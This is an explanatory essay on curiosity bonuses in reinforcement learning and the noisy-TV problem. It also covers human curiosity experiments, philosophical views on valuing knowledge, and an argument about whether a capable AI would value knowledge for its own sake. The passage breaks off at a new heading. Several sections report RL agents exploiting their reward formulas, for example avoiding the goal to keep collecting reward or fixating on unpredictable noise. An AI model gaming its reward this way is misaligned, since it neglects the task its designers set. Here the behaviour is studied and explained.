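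The potential has to be useful as well as harmless. In a simulation of a car stuck in a valley, a reward for being far from the lowest point taught the car to avoid the goal, because reaching it would have ended the rewards. Using the car's current distance from the lowest point as a potential removed the problem but didn't help the car learn. Using the greatest distance it had reached helped it get to the goal sooner, because it no longer lost reward when it rolled back to gather speed.

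The bonuses described above differ in whether they fade.

| Bonus | Does it fade? | Effect on the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| Change in a fixed potential | It cancels out | None |
| Visit counts | Yes, with each visit | Shrinks as the agent covers its world |
| Information gain | Yes, as beliefs settle | Shrinks as the agent learns |
| Learning progress | Yes, when learning stops | Shrinks as the agent learns |
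| Random network distillation | Yes, but slowly for rare situations | Can last a long time |
| Prediction error | Only where the agent can learn to predict | Can be permanent |
| Variety of actions | No | Permanent |

The bonus takes as long to fade as the agent takes to learn. In a world with more situations than the agent could ever visit, a bonus for new ones might never run out, and the agent could keep neglecting part of its task indefinitely to seek them out.

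An engineer can also turn the bonus down on a fixed schedule, as in the formula that Alet and colleagues found, but this can hurt performance. In *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*, Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave agents in Montezuma's Revenge a random network distillation bonus and steadily lowered its weight to zero by the middle of training. The agents did well at first, but their scores fell quickly as the bonus ran out and never recovered, even though the score was then their only reward.

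Another way to protect the task is to give the bonus during each game and take it all back at the end. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, proved that this leaves the optimal policy unchanged, and the method worked in small grid worlds. In Montezuma's Revenge, agents trained this way never scored a point. Later penalties are discounted, so they must be much larger than the early rewards they cancel. With a discount factor of 0.99, cancelling one point after 1,000 steps takes a penalty of more than 20,000. Taking each bonus back one step after giving it avoided such large penalties, but those agents still scored less than agents with an ordinary bonus.

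In 2025, Forbes and colleagues proposed a method that changes the exploration bonus only when it would alter which actions look best for the task. If an action is worse for the score, the method reduces its bonus until the action's total reward is also worse. The agent can therefore keep receiving bonuses indefinitely, as long as they don't lead it to a lower score. This guarantee assumes that the agent can identify which actions are good for its score. Early in training it can't, so the best version left the bonus uncorrected at first and introduced the corrections gradually. Over 20 runs, that version scored significantly higher than random network distillation alone.

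## Why does a curious machine get stuck on a noisy television?

A bonus for prediction error fades only where an agent can learn to predict. Suppose an agent's bonus is its squared prediction error. It can watch a screen that shows a fair coin flip at every step, 1 for heads and 0 for tails, or walk along an unfamiliar corridor. At the screen, its best prediction is always 0.5, which is off by 0.5 whichever way the coin lands, so it earns 0.25 a step forever. In the corridor, its bonus starts at 1 and halves with each visit.

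| Steps | Total bonus at the screen | Total bonus in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.88 |
| 8 | 2 | 1.99 |
| 100 | 25 | just under 2 |

If the agent can switch between them, it earns the most by visiting the corridor two or three times and watching the screen from then on. It would gain from leaving the screen for another unfamiliar corridor only if that corridor were close. The first two visits to a new corridor earn it 1 more than the same time at the screen, but it loses 0.25 for each step along a familiar route, so a round trip of more than four steps isn't worth making.

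Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after an agent that watches static on a television. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2022), in *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation*, trace it to Schmidhuber's 1991 work. In *Simple Algorithmic Principles of Discovery, Subjective Beauty, Selective Attention* (2007), Schmidhuber contrasted an agent watching a screen of white noise, which it can't predict at all, with one that always stays in the dark and can predict everything. Neither sees anything interesting. People can be drawn to randomness too, and OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction based rewards* compares the trapped agent to a gambler at a slot machine.

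Engineers wanted to reward learning, and they used surprise as a stand-in because it is easier to measure. This works in the corridor, where the agent learns from each surprise, but the screen keeps surprising the agent after it has stopped learning. That would do little harm if the agent came across the screen only occasionally. However, training for the largest possible bonus leads the agent to the places where surprise and learning differ most.

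### Errors that experience can remove

The average squared error has two parts:

average squared error = (prediction − true average)² + variance

If the agent predicts 0.9 for the coin, the first part is 0.4², or 0.16, and the second is 0.25. More flips will teach it to predict 0.5, which removes the first part, but no number of flips will remove the second. The first part comes from reducible (or epistemic) uncertainty and the second from irreducible (or aleatoric) uncertainty.

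In their work on random network distillation, Burda and colleagues list four reasons why a prediction may be wrong:

- The agent has seen too few similar examples.
- The outcome is random.
- The agent lacks information it needs, or its model is too simple to represent the answer.
- The model could represent the answer, but training fails to find it.

Only the first is a good reason to explore. The last two can trap an agent even in a world with no randomness. Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, give the example of a robot arm playing with a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary mechanics, but predicting where each will land is so hard that the robot might never move on to another object. Mavor-Parker and colleagues imagine a warehouse robot that keeps watching another robot because it doesn't understand what the other is trying to do.

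What counts as noise depends partly on the learner. The digits of pi are completely determined, but a small network that sees them one at a time would probably never learn to predict them. A more capable agent would find fewer things unpredictable and so get stuck in fewer places, but it still couldn't predict the flips of a fair coin.

### A television in a maze

Burda and colleagues did not see this problem in the games of their large-scale study, so they built a nine-room maze to produce it. The agent started in the room farthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It got 1 point for reaching the goal and none for anything else. Without a curiosity bonus, it never found the goal. With a bonus for prediction error, it usually learned to reach the goal every time.

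Burda and colleagues then put a television in the maze and gave the agent an extra action that changed the channel at random. They tested the same two kinds of agent as in the games, one with features like those of the Intrinsic Curiosity Module and one with features from a random network. The television drastically slowed learning for both, though some agents reached the goal consistently after long training.

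The television therefore delayed these agents but did not always hold them permanently. They still got a point for reaching the goal, which gave them a reason to leave that an agent with only the bonus would not have had.

The first kind of agent should ignore a television that changes channels by itself, just as it ignores leaves in a breeze, because neither helps it infer its own actions. But once the agent holds the remote control, a new picture is evidence that it just pressed the button. To infer that action, the first network has to detect that the picture changed, so the features have to include something about the picture. The second network then has to predict the features of a randomly chosen picture, which it keeps failing to do.

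### Predicting something that isn't random

Random network distillation seems to avoid the noisy-TV problem, because its predictor only has to match a target network that never changes. The method's designers had run into the problem in Montezuma's Revenge, where their controller sometimes repeated the agent's last action instead of carrying out the one it had just chosen. The agent could not reliably predict whether it would cross into the next room, so if it was rewarded for prediction error, it could keep earning a bonus at the doorway. In 2018, OpenAI described the method as immune to the problem.

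Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that random network distillation can work poorly when an agent's own actions produce noise. In one experiment, agents explored grids of four or six rooms, and one of their actions did nothing except fill about half of the agent's next view with random numbers. Agents with random network distillation explored well without this action and poorly with it. The same thing happened in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders when an extra action replaced the next frame with random photographs.

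The target always gives the same numbers for the same picture, but a noisy television shows pictures at random. A coin has only two sides, so the predictor soon learns the target's numbers for both. A screen of just 20 dots, each black or white, can show more than a million pictures. Almost every picture is new to the predictor, so it keeps making errors.

A better predictor would not necessarily solve this. Burda and colleagues considered the objection that a powerful enough predictor might match the target on every possible screen. It would then make no errors on the television or in an unexplored room, so the bonus would disappear everywhere. The method works only if the predictor does badly on unfamiliar screens, which include every new random picture on the television.

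Forbes and colleagues regard the agents that kept jumping over skulls in Montezuma's Revenge as another case of the noisy-TV problem. If they are right, the method is vulnerable to the problem even in a game where no one has added a television.

### Subtracting the noise

Mavor-Parker and colleagues proposed that the agent estimate how random each outcome is and subtract this from its bonus. Their network makes two predictions, one of what the agent will see next and one of how much this will vary:

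bonus = squared error − λ × predicted variance

The weight λ sets how much of the estimated noise to subtract. If λ is 1, an agent that has learned how the coin behaves gets a bonus of 0.25 − 0.25 = 0 for watching it. In the grids, agents with this bonus explored almost as well with the source of noise as without it. In Super Mario Bros. with a screen of random pixels, this method was the only one tested that did not fail badly.

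Mavor-Parker and colleagues also found an unplanned noisy television in the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives through mazes robbing banks, which move to random places whenever the car enters or leaves a maze. Agents with the Intrinsic Curiosity Module kept driving in and out, dropping dynamite that went off at unpredictable times. When the researchers subtracted the estimated noise from the module's curiosity bonus, the agent avoided the trap. Another version, which predicted pixels, learned that the police don't chase a car that robs no banks, so it could explore undisturbed. It explored well in four of five runs and stopped exploring in the fifth.

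This method's weakness is that the agent has to learn how much noise to expect. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that such estimates can be unreliable in unfamiliar places, which is where an exploring agent most needs them. The agent gets no bonus for a new room if it mistakes its own ignorance for noise, and it gets stuck on the television again if it expects too little noise. In the grids, one setting controlled how readily the network predicted noise. At the best value, agents found 92 new situations with the television present. At ten times that value, they found 5 with the television and 85 without it.

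### Asking several models

Another approach is to train several models and reward the agent where their predictions differ. Pathak and colleagues used five models, which started from different random settings and trained on different samples of the agent's experience. The bonus is the variance of their predictions. Early on, the five might predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 for the coin, which gives a bonus of 0.04. After many flips they all predict about 0.5. These predictions are still wrong at every flip, but they are nearly the same, so the bonus is close to 0.

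Pathak and colleagues checked this with pictures of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another picture of a 0, while a 1 led to a picture of a random digit from 2 to 9. However much the model trained, the bonus for prediction error stayed higher for the 1s, but the bonus for disagreement fell almost to zero for both. In the maze with the television and the remote control, agents rewarded for disagreement also did better than those rewarded for prediction error. Without the television, the two did about equally well.

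Another advantage of this bonus is that the agent can calculate it before acting, because the models can disagree about an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Pathak and colleagues used the bonus to train a real robot arm, which learned to handle objects in fewer than 1,000 attempts. When the arm was given new objects, about 67 per cent of its actions touched one, compared with 17 per cent for random movements.

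But the models' predictions about noise agree only after the models have been trained on enough of it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that disagreement worked in their grids but failed in Super Mario Bros., and that random pixels distracted the agents more than random photographs. Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022) note in *Curiosity in Hindsight* that the predictions of large models often converge too early, which would remove the bonus while the agent still had something to learn.

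### Explaining an outcome afterwards

Jarrett and colleagues start with a player who bets that a die will land on six and loses. She could not have predicted this, but afterwards she can infer that the die showed some number from one to five, which fully explains the loss. She has no need to bet again to understand the game. Someone who didn't know the rules could not have explained the loss even afterwards, and might learn something from another bet.

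Their method therefore rewards the agent for outcomes it can't explain in hindsight. After each step, one network takes in the outcome and produces a list of numbers meant to represent the luck involved. A second network tries to reconstruct the outcome from the earlier situation, the action and this list. The bonus grows with the error in that reconstruction.

If the list contained a copy of the outcome, the second network could reconstruct everything, and the agent would never get a bonus. To prevent this, Jarrett and colleagues add a penalty if the list reveals anything about the situation or the action. The list can therefore include the side on which a coin lands, which has nothing to do with where the agent is standing, but not the layout of a new room, which depends on which door the agent opened.

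They proved that this bonus falls to zero once the agent has learned how its world works, however random that world is, provided the networks can represent the truth. They then added the method to BYOL-Explore, an agent rewarded for errors in predicting its own compressed description of what it will see next.

In a small maze, random pixels appeared whenever the agent chose to do nothing. The original BYOL-Explore got stuck immediately and kept choosing to do nothing. Random network distillation also did badly. The version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge with the unreliable controller, the original made almost no progress on its bonus alone, while the hindsight version explored most of the rooms. With a reliable controller, the two did equally well.

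Jarrett and colleagues ran each of these comparisons three times, but ran a broader test on ten Atari games only once. The large differences in the maze and in Montezuma's Revenge are unlikely to be due to chance, but the results for individual games in the broader test are much less certain.

### Rewarding improvement

Schmidhuber's own solution was to reward learning progress. At the coin-flip screen, the error is the same before and after each flip, so the agent gets no reward. In the corridor, it gets 0.5 for the first improvement, 0.25 for the second and so on, for a total of just under 1. The corridor now gives the larger bonus. Schmidhuber's 2010 paper, *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)*, describes a world with red boxes of new, easily learned patterns and blue boxes of white noise. An agent that is rewarded for progress just has to learn to open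 the next red box.

Measuring progress is harder than this suggests. Suppose the agent moves its prediction a tenth of the way towards each result, and measures its error on the same flip before and after. It predicts 0.5, sees heads and moves to 0.55. Its squared error on that flip falls from 0.25 to about 0.20, so it gets a bonus of about 0.05, although it has learned nothing about the coin. The next flip moves its prediction again and brings another bonus. With this rule the bonus is always 19 per cent of the squared error, so the agent is still rewarded for surprise, but at a lower rate. An ideal learner would avoid this by adjusting its prediction less as evidence accumulated.

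*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) identifies a different obstacle for models that learn only from the examples in their input. Learning progress, as usually defined, depends on the model's new error on something it has already seen, so it generally can't be calculated from the errors the model makes as it predicts each new observation. *Gradient-Momentum Coupling* (2026) proposes looking at how a network's internal numbers change instead of its predictions, and notes that researchers haven't agreed on what counts as progress.

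*Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) measures improvement on observations the model has not yet trained on. A second network learns how large the model's errors were in each situation before its latest update. The bonus is this predicted error minus the updated model's actual error, both on a logarithmic scale. For a coin flip, the old and new errors are equal on average, so the bonuses and penalties cancel. Hou and colleagues proved that, for a simple kind of noise, the bonus is zero when the agent has gained no information.

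One test used a simulated car in a valley. An extra control could freeze the car and show the agent random numbers instead of the car's position and speed. The table gives the share of possible position-speed combinations that agents reached with each bonus.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Learning progress (Hou and colleagues) | 76.5% | 67.0% |
| Disagreement among models | 91.2% | 61.0% |
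| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% |
| Error in predicting action-related features | 90.9% | 12.8% |

Adding noise reduced exploration least with the learning-progress bonus. But its lead over the disagreement bonus in the noisy version was small compared with the variation between its five runs. Without noise, it led to clearly less exploration, so one of the simpler bonuses would have been a better choice for a world known to contain little randomness.

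The method also did well in more complicated worlds. In a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit, its agents reached an average of 1,348 across three versions of the maze, two of them noisy. The next best method averaged about 95 fewer, although one competitor did slightly better in the version without noise. In Montezuma's Revenge, Hou and colleagues report meaningful scores within 20 million steps, while random network distillation needed 50 million.

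### What would a perfect bonus-seeker do?

An agent may fail in such experiments because its bonus rewards the wrong thing or because it hasn't learned to get the bonus. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) separates these causes by working out mathematically what an agent would do if it maximised its bonus perfectly.

The agent faces a machine with an alarm that will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At the start, the agent must choose permanently between two modes. In the first, the machine reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off its display. In the second, the machine doesn't reveal this, but its display keeps showing random digits and colours whenever the agent presses a button. The agent already knows exactly how the display works, so it has nothing to learn from it. In both modes,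 the agent will hear the alarm if it rings.

An agent rewarded for surprise always chooses the display. So does an agent rewarded for how much control it has over what it will see, or one rewarded for rarely seen observations if it has at least 64 steps to collect its bonus. More intelligence would not help these agents, because they already understand the display perfectly and choose it for its bonus, which is the largest available.

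An agent rewarded for information gain chooses to find out about the alarm, whether the agent has a fixed number of steps or values later bonuses slightly less than earlier ones. The display can't change the agent's beliefs, so the agent earns nothing by watching it. *AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of idealised agents, shows the same difference in a grid with a source of noise next to the starting square. Two agents rewarded for unpredictability stay and watch the noise, while one rewarded for information gain explores normally. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), agents of both kinds eventually do as well as possible in worlds without randomness.

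The trap therefore comes from particular bonuses, and an artificial agent can seek knowledge without falling into it. An agent that investigates only to serve its other goals would also avoid it, unless the coin flips mattered to its decisions.

Even so, a bonus that ignores noise can fail in other ways. Viteri and colleagues tested one that adds up how far every probability moves. Suppose an agent starts with 16 equally likely combinations of four yes-or-no facts. It can learn all four facts at once, or learn three of them one at a time and never learn the fourth. Learning all four at once earns 1.875, while learning three separately earns 1 each, for a total of 3. The agent therefore chooses to know less, because the bonus is larger when its beliefs change in several steps. Information gain avoids this mistake because it is higher for learning all four facts (4 bits) than for learning three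 (3 bits).

Information gain has its own weakness if the agent has unlimited time and doesn't mind waiting. The agent expects to gain 2 bits about the alarm in either mode, because a long enough silence makes it almost certain that the alarm will never ring. So it is indifferent between getting the answer immediately and never being completely sure. Viteri and colleagues proved that this can't happen when the number of possible worlds is finite and the agent gives each of them some chance of being real.

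They also constructed a score that is higher whenever one way of exploring provides strictly more evidence than another, even with infinitely many possible worlds. But no general procedure can calculate this score, so engineers can't use it directly as a bonus. In small tests, a simplified version that they could calculate beat a standard measure of belief change in 18 of 22 sets of worlds, lost in two and tied in two.

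## How does human interest differ from what these rewards measure?

A machine rewarded for surprise keeps watching a screen of static, but most people soon look for something else to do. Psychologists have studied what holds human interest by recording what people look at or choose to work on when no option pays more than another.

### What holds attention

Kidd, Piantadosi and Aslin (2012), in *The Goldilocks Effect*, showed seven- and eight-month-old infants a patterned box on a screen. The box opened repeatedly, revealing either a toy or nothing. The toy was nearly always there in some sequences and rarely there in others. Each sequence ran until the infant looked away for one second.

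The researchers measured each event's surprise in bits. An event with probability *p* carries −log₂ *p* bits, so less likely events carry more. The probabilities came from a simple model that starts with no expectations and learns from what the box has shown so far. After ten toys in a row, such a model gives another toy a probability of 11/12, so another toy would carry about 0.1 bits and an empty box about 3.6.

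The 42 infants were most likely to look away when an event carried very little information or a great deal, and least likely when it carried around 1.25 bits, which corresponds to a probability of about 42 per cent. The effect was small, but it was larger in a second experiment, in which 30 infants watched three boxes with a different toy in each.

Kidd and colleagues suggest that infants avoid wasting attention on things they already know or can't learn. But a preference for moderate surprise would not be enough, because each flip of a fair coin carries one bit of surprise, close to the level the infants preferred, however many flips they watch. The infants eventually stopped watching nearly every sequence, and only 2.4 per cent of the one-box sequences held an infant's attention for the full 60 seconds allowed. They may have learned what they could, or they may have lost interest in the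 boxes.

A preference for learning progress would solve the problem of the coin. *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (Ten, Kaushik and colleagues, 2021) tested whether adults have one. Online, 382 people guessed which of two foods a cartoon monster liked, and found out at once whether they were right. In three of the four monster families, a rule linked a monster's looks to its food, and in the fourth the answer was random. After 15 compulsory guesses with each family, people made 250 more with whichever families they chose. The researchers told one group to learn as much as possible about all four families and warned them of a test, but gave the other group no goal. Everyone received a dollar, however well they did.

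| What decided the monster's food | Share of guesses, no goal | Share of guesses, told to learn |
|---|---|---|
| One feature | 33% | 21% |
| One feature, while another varied | 21% | 19% |
| Two features together | 22% | 23% |
| Nothing (random) | 23% | 37% |

The people who were trying to learn spent the most time where there was no rule to learn. This is understandable, because someone who makes no progress can't easily tell whether there is no rule or they just haven't found it yet.

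Ten and colleagues then compared formulas for predicting people's choices. For over 70 per cent of people in each group, the best formula combined how often they had recently been right with how much that rate had changed. So people do seem to notice their own progress, and relying on it helped. Of those guided mainly by progress, 64 per cent mastered all three learnable families, compared with 35 per cent of those who simply chose whatever they were getting wrong.

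The same idea may explain the older finding that people are most curious about things they half know. *The Curious U* (Ten, Oudeyer and colleagues, 2025) reviews seven theories of this pattern and concludes that it is a by-product of trying to learn as much as possible in limited time. Someone who knows almost everything about a subject has little left to learn, and a beginner may learn very slowly.

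### When novelty should attract

People are also drawn to things they know nothing about, such as a new toy or an unfamiliar street. Dubey and Griffiths, in *Reconciling Novelty and Complexity through a Rational Analysis of Curiosity*, argue that either taste can be sensible, depending on which facts a person is likely to need later. In their model, the benefit of a little more study of a topic is

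benefit = *p* × γ × e^(−γ*h*)

where *p* is the chance that the topic will come up, *h* is how much the person has already seen of it, and γ is how quickly she learns it. If every topic is equally likely to come up, the benefit is greatest when *h* is zero, so she should study whatever is newest to her. But often the things people have met most are also the things they will meet again. If *p* rises in proportion to *h*, the benefit peaks at *h* = 1/γ, when she has about a 63 per cent chance of knowing the right response. Dubey and Griffiths give the example of somebody in San Francisco, who has little reason to wonder about the weather in Kakamega, in Kenya, until she takes a job there.

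An experiment tested this with 303 people and 40 trivia questions. People could wait ten extra seconds to see an answer, and later earned 8 cents for each correct answer in a ten-question quiz. When the quiz favoured questions they already felt sure of, people mostly chose to see answers to questions they were moderately confident about. When the quiz drew questions at random, they chose the ones they knew least about.

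These people were preparing for a paid quiz, so the result shows that they can aim their questions at what will be useful. It is weaker evidence of what they would wonder about otherwise. The model is a simple version of the value of information and assigns zero value to a topic that will never come up, so it can't explain why people pay to learn the result of a lottery a few seconds early.

### Fifty pictures that lead nowhere

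In *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments*, Modirshanechi, Lin and colleagues (2025) put people in a situation like that of the machine with the television, which has a task to do and a source of endless novelty nearby. The experiments described above did not quite do this.

Each participant saw a picture with three grey disks under it, and clicking a disk led to another picture. Six pictures formed a path to a prize. On each of these, one disk led a step forward and another led to a dead end, from which people had to start the path again. On the fourth picture, the remaining disk led into a region of 50 other pictures. There, two disks led to another of the 50 at random, and the third always led back to the path. Nothing in the region was worth money. The researchers arranged for everybody's first click on the fourth picture to lead into the region, so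 that nobody could miss it.

Participants had to find a prize five times. They knew that there were three prizes, worth 2, 3 and 4 Swiss francs, but not where they were. In practice everyone reached the same prize every time, because the chance of reaching either of the others was about one in a hundred million, but its value varied between participants. Of the 57 people in the analysis, 21 kept finding 2 francs, 19 found 3 and 17 found 4. Those who found 2 francs had good reason to look for a better prize, while those who found 4 had none.

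During the first search, people learned to avoid the dead ends and spent more and more time among the random pictures. Once they had found the prize, they could return to it in five or six clicks. The lower their prize, the longer they took to go back and the more of that time they spent among the random pictures. The 2-franc group showed no sign of losing interest, and their searches were about as long in the fifth and final round as in the second. Some people in the 4-franc group also kept visiting the random pictures, though less.

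Most of them had learned how the pictures were connected. Afterwards, the researchers gave everyone a sheet of the pictures and asked them to draw the connections. More than half drew the whole path correctly, and at least three quarters got each individual link right.

Modirshanechi and colleagues then fitted four learning programs to people's clicks. One had a bonus for novelty, meaning pictures it had rarely seen, one for surprise and one for information gain, while the fourth had no bonus. The novelty program fitted best in all three groups, with information gain second. By the fifth round it predicted more than 60 per cent of clicks, compared with a third for guessing. An ideal seeker of information gain would have lost interest in the region as it learned how the disks worked. A novelty-seeker keeps going back because visits are spread over 50 pictures, so each one stays rarer than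 the pictures on the path. After 50 random jumps, about 18 of the 50 pictures would still be new.

The program has about 30 adjustable settings, and Modirshanechi and colleagues describe it as a summary of what people did, which may not match what went on in their heads. The experiment also calls for caution because clicking took nothing but time. In addition, the 2-franc group correctly believed that better prizes existed, and for all they knew, a picture they hadn't tried might lead to one. *Novelty is not surprise*, which reports an earlier experiment by the same group, notes that going to rarely visited places is a natural way to look for a reward whose location is unknown. It adds that people asked to draw an accurate map might explore differently.

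The published figures may, however, understate the distraction. The researchers excluded four people as inattentive because, after the first round, they took more than three times as many clicks as the rest of their group. Three of the four were in the 4-franc group. If these people were actually exploring, the exclusion removed the most distracted participants.

Modirshanechi and colleagues conclude that their results appear to contradict the long-standing belief that people don't fall for the noisy television. They point out that their participants were doing something closer to changing channels or scrolling through videos on a phone than to staring passively at static.

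A lasting preference for rarely visited places could still be useful outside the laboratory. In *Merits of Curiosity*, Gruaz, Modirshanechi and colleagues simulated agents with six kinds of bonus in many artificial worlds. Information gain was usually best for discovering places and learning how they were connected, while novelty was best for spreading visits evenly, which matters in a world that keeps changing. A mixture of the two came close to the best result on every measure.

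### Truths nobody wants

People may later regret what held their attention, so what attracts them is a poor guide to what they value. Many would say, on reflection, that they value knowledge, but they can't mean all knowledge. The philosopher Ernest Sosa imagined somebody on a beach who scoops up a handful of sand and carefully counts the grains. She learns something nobody knew before, but hardly anyone would think it was worth her time.

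A bonus for information gain would instead reward her more for learning the exact count than for learning whether there is life under the ice of Jupiter's moon Europa. If she starts out thinking that every number from 10,001 to 20,000 is equally likely, the exact count gives her about 13 bits. Finding out about Europa gives her one bit if she thinks life there is as likely as not.

Most people wouldn't care to know the number of grains in a handful even if somebody told them, so it doesn't seem right that the count is worth a little to them but less than the time it takes. A better explanation is that people want true answers to the questions they care about, rather than truths in general, and they can care about a question without having any use for the answer. Hume made a similar point when he said that a truth has to seem important before pursuing it gives any pleasure. Yet people want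 to know the number of sweets in a jar once they have made a guess, though it is no more important than the number of grains in a handful.

Some questions seem worth caring about, perhaps partly because their answers help us understand something. Suppose one student has memorised the times of high tide for a whole year, and another has learned how the moon and the sun pull on the sea. The first may know more facts, but the second can explain why tides are larger at a new moon and what would happen if the moon were closer. Most people who love science would rather be the second student.

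Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, separates knowledge from information in a similar way. In the engineer's sense of information, a screen of static carries as much as a screen can. If it has 1,000 dots, each black or white at random, every new image carries 1,000 bits, and no shorter description will reproduce it. But the static has no pattern for anyone to come to know. Animals, too, seem to want more than a stream of new sights. Nagel describes an experiment in which rhesus monkeys worked at a mechanical puzzle with six catches and levers until they could open it reliably, although they could see from the start that there was no food inside.

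Schmidhuber's reward for finding shorter descriptions comes closest to rewarding understanding, of the bonuses that engineers have tried or proposed. It would reward finding a theory of tides, which can replace a very long table of measurements, but not counting sand, which shortens no description. But it would also be high for noticing that a complicated wallpaper repeats every 64 centimetres, because it depends on how much shorter the description gets, not on whether anyone cares what is described.

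### Knowing and seeming to know

A person may also want the feeling of understanding more than the understanding itself. A thought experiment in Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) helps to separate the two. It describes a machine that can give you any experience you like. While you float in a tank, the machine makes you feel that you are writing a great novel or making a friend, and you don't know that it isn't real. Nozick thought that most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if we are.

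If that is right, it applies to knowledge too. A biologist in the tank could feel all the excitement of discovering a new species without having found one. Nagel treats knowledge as a state that a person can be in only about things that are true, so the biologist would know nothing about her species, however sure she felt. A mathematician might do better, since a proof worked out in a tank is still a proof, provided that she did the reasoning herself and the machine didn't just make her feel that she had.

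Refusing the machine is ambiguous evidence, though, because people might refuse because they would miss their families, distrust machines, or prefer the life they have. When the philosopher Felipe De Brigard instead asked people to imagine learning that they were already in such a machine, many chose to stay.

A narrower choice avoids some of these problems. Suppose a palaeontologist has wondered for ten years why the trilobites died out. She can have the true explanation or a false one that she will never doubt and that will please her just as much. She will forget having chosen, and nothing else in her life will change. If she only wanted to stop wondering, she would have no reason to prefer either. I. J. Good's ideal agent would have no preference either, unless trilobites affected its other goals. Most palaeontologists would probably choose the truth.

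A curiosity bonus can't register the difference, because a convincing simulation earns the agent as much as the real world does.

### The same game in new colours

Yudkowsky's *In Praise of Boredom* ranks boredom with sympathy and consciousness among the human qualities without which the future would lose most of its value. By boredom he means an aversion to doing the same thing over and over, which keeps people moving on to new things. He thinks people value novelty, and he counts something as new if it contains something to learn that earlier insights don't already cover.

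Playing one level of Super Mario Brothers forever ought therefore to be boring, and just as boring if the colours of the pixels changed slightly each time. A bonus based on visit counts could treat every recoloured screen as a new place. The 50 random pictures were much like those recoloured screens, because every one of them worked the same way. People kept clicking through them anyway, so at least in that experiment their attention followed a cruder rule than Yudkowsky's. This is consistent with his essay, which is about how boredom should work in the long run. He expects our actual feelings of boredom to respond to simple signals such as repetition and predictability.

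Some repetition doesn't make a life worse. Nobody wants to get bored with breathing, which never changes but makes everything else possible. Nor should anyone get bored with changing their mind in response to evidence, since that can lead to endless different discoveries. Yudkowsky concludes that people should seek novelty at a level between basic processes like breathing and general commitments like thinking. To illustrate the danger of looking at the wrong level, he describes a conscious chess program that enjoys every game as new until it can watch its own code and sees the same few routines running at every move.

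The economist Robin Hanson objected that this might be Yudkowsky's idea of boredom and not the human one. Plenty of people are happy to keep winning the same way year after year, as long as they keep getting money and admiration. When they do want something new, such as a car every year, they want it as a sign of status and don't expect to learn anything from it.

Other readers of *In Praise of Boredom* replied that such lives only look repetitive from a distance, and that they differ enough from year to year to teach people something. The same people, they said, would find it unbearable to live through one video-game level again and again. Another suggestion was that people value learning when they think about their lives as a whole, even if they don't act on it from day to day. But one reader partly agreed with Hanson, pointing to people who have played the same racing game thousands of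 times and still love it.

The replies are convincing that hardly anyone could stand exact repetition. They are less convincing about whether people want to learn, because a new car or restaurant can relieve boredom without teaching anyone much. The monster experiment offers some support to both sides. People with no goal spent a third of their guesses on the easiest family, more than on any other. Yet nearly a third of them mastered all three learnable families, though they could have earned the same dollar with less effort. Some people may badly want a steady supply of insight, while others may not care much about it.

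### Interest, bonus and value of information

| | Human interest | Curiosity bonus | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| What is it directed at? | Questions a person cares about, but often just whatever is new | Whatever the formula measures, such as rarity or surprise | Answers that could improve a decision |
| When does it stop? | Often when there is nothing left to learn, but sometimes long after | When the formula gives zero, which may never happen | When no answer is worth the cost of getting it |
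| Does its holder endorse it? | Often, though people also regret some of it | The trained agents described so far had no opinion | Yes, as a means |

The last row matters most to whether knowledge is an end in itself. Suppose somebody could have her boredom removed, so that one level of one game would delight her forever. Yudkowsky would see this as a terrible loss. One of his readers saw no reason to refuse once we had met our obligations to others, and a person who cares only about pleasure should agree. An adviser who gave perfect instructions but never explained them would suit an optimizer, but would be maddening to somebody who wants to understand the world.

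## Would a capable AI come to value knowledge for its own sake?

Evolution gave people a drive to find things out, and engineers can give a machine something similar. Neither fact settles whether an AI far more capable than people would want knowledge that its other goals didn't need. On the website of *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that it probably would not. Their argument has four steps:

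1. An AI can do the useful work of curiosity by estimating what information is worth.
2. An AI that doesn't already want knowledge for its own sake has no reason to give itself that desire.
3. An AI that starts out with a curiosity drive may replace it with something more efficient.
4. If some drive does survive, it is unlikely to resemble human curiosity.

It makes sense that they are surer of the last claim than of their prediction that the AI will simply calculate, because the prediction depends on each of the first three claims, while the last claim could be true even if all three were false.

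### Doing the work without the drive

No agent can calculate the value of every piece of information exactly, so a real AI would often rely on rough rules about what to investigate. But following a rule is different from having a desire. A nurse washes her hands before seeing each patient without working out the risk of infection. She doesn't value handwashing for its own sake, and would stop if infections disappeared. Similarly, an AI could look into every strange noise without valuing the knowledge for its own sake.

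Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Stockfish, a program that plays chess better than any human without being happy when it wins. Stockfish shows that a machine can plan well without feelings, but it is less useful for understanding curiosity. It starts with the rules of chess and sees the whole board, whereas an AI in the outside world has to discover how things work. The simulated bird that remembered where it had looked for worms is a closer comparison, because remembering helped it more than a drive to try unfamiliar actions would have.

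Yudkowsky and Soares expect that real AIs will probably decide what to investigate by some method other than human feelings or a textbook formula. They claim only that the useful part of curiosity doesn't depend on enjoying it.

### Car doors and pawns

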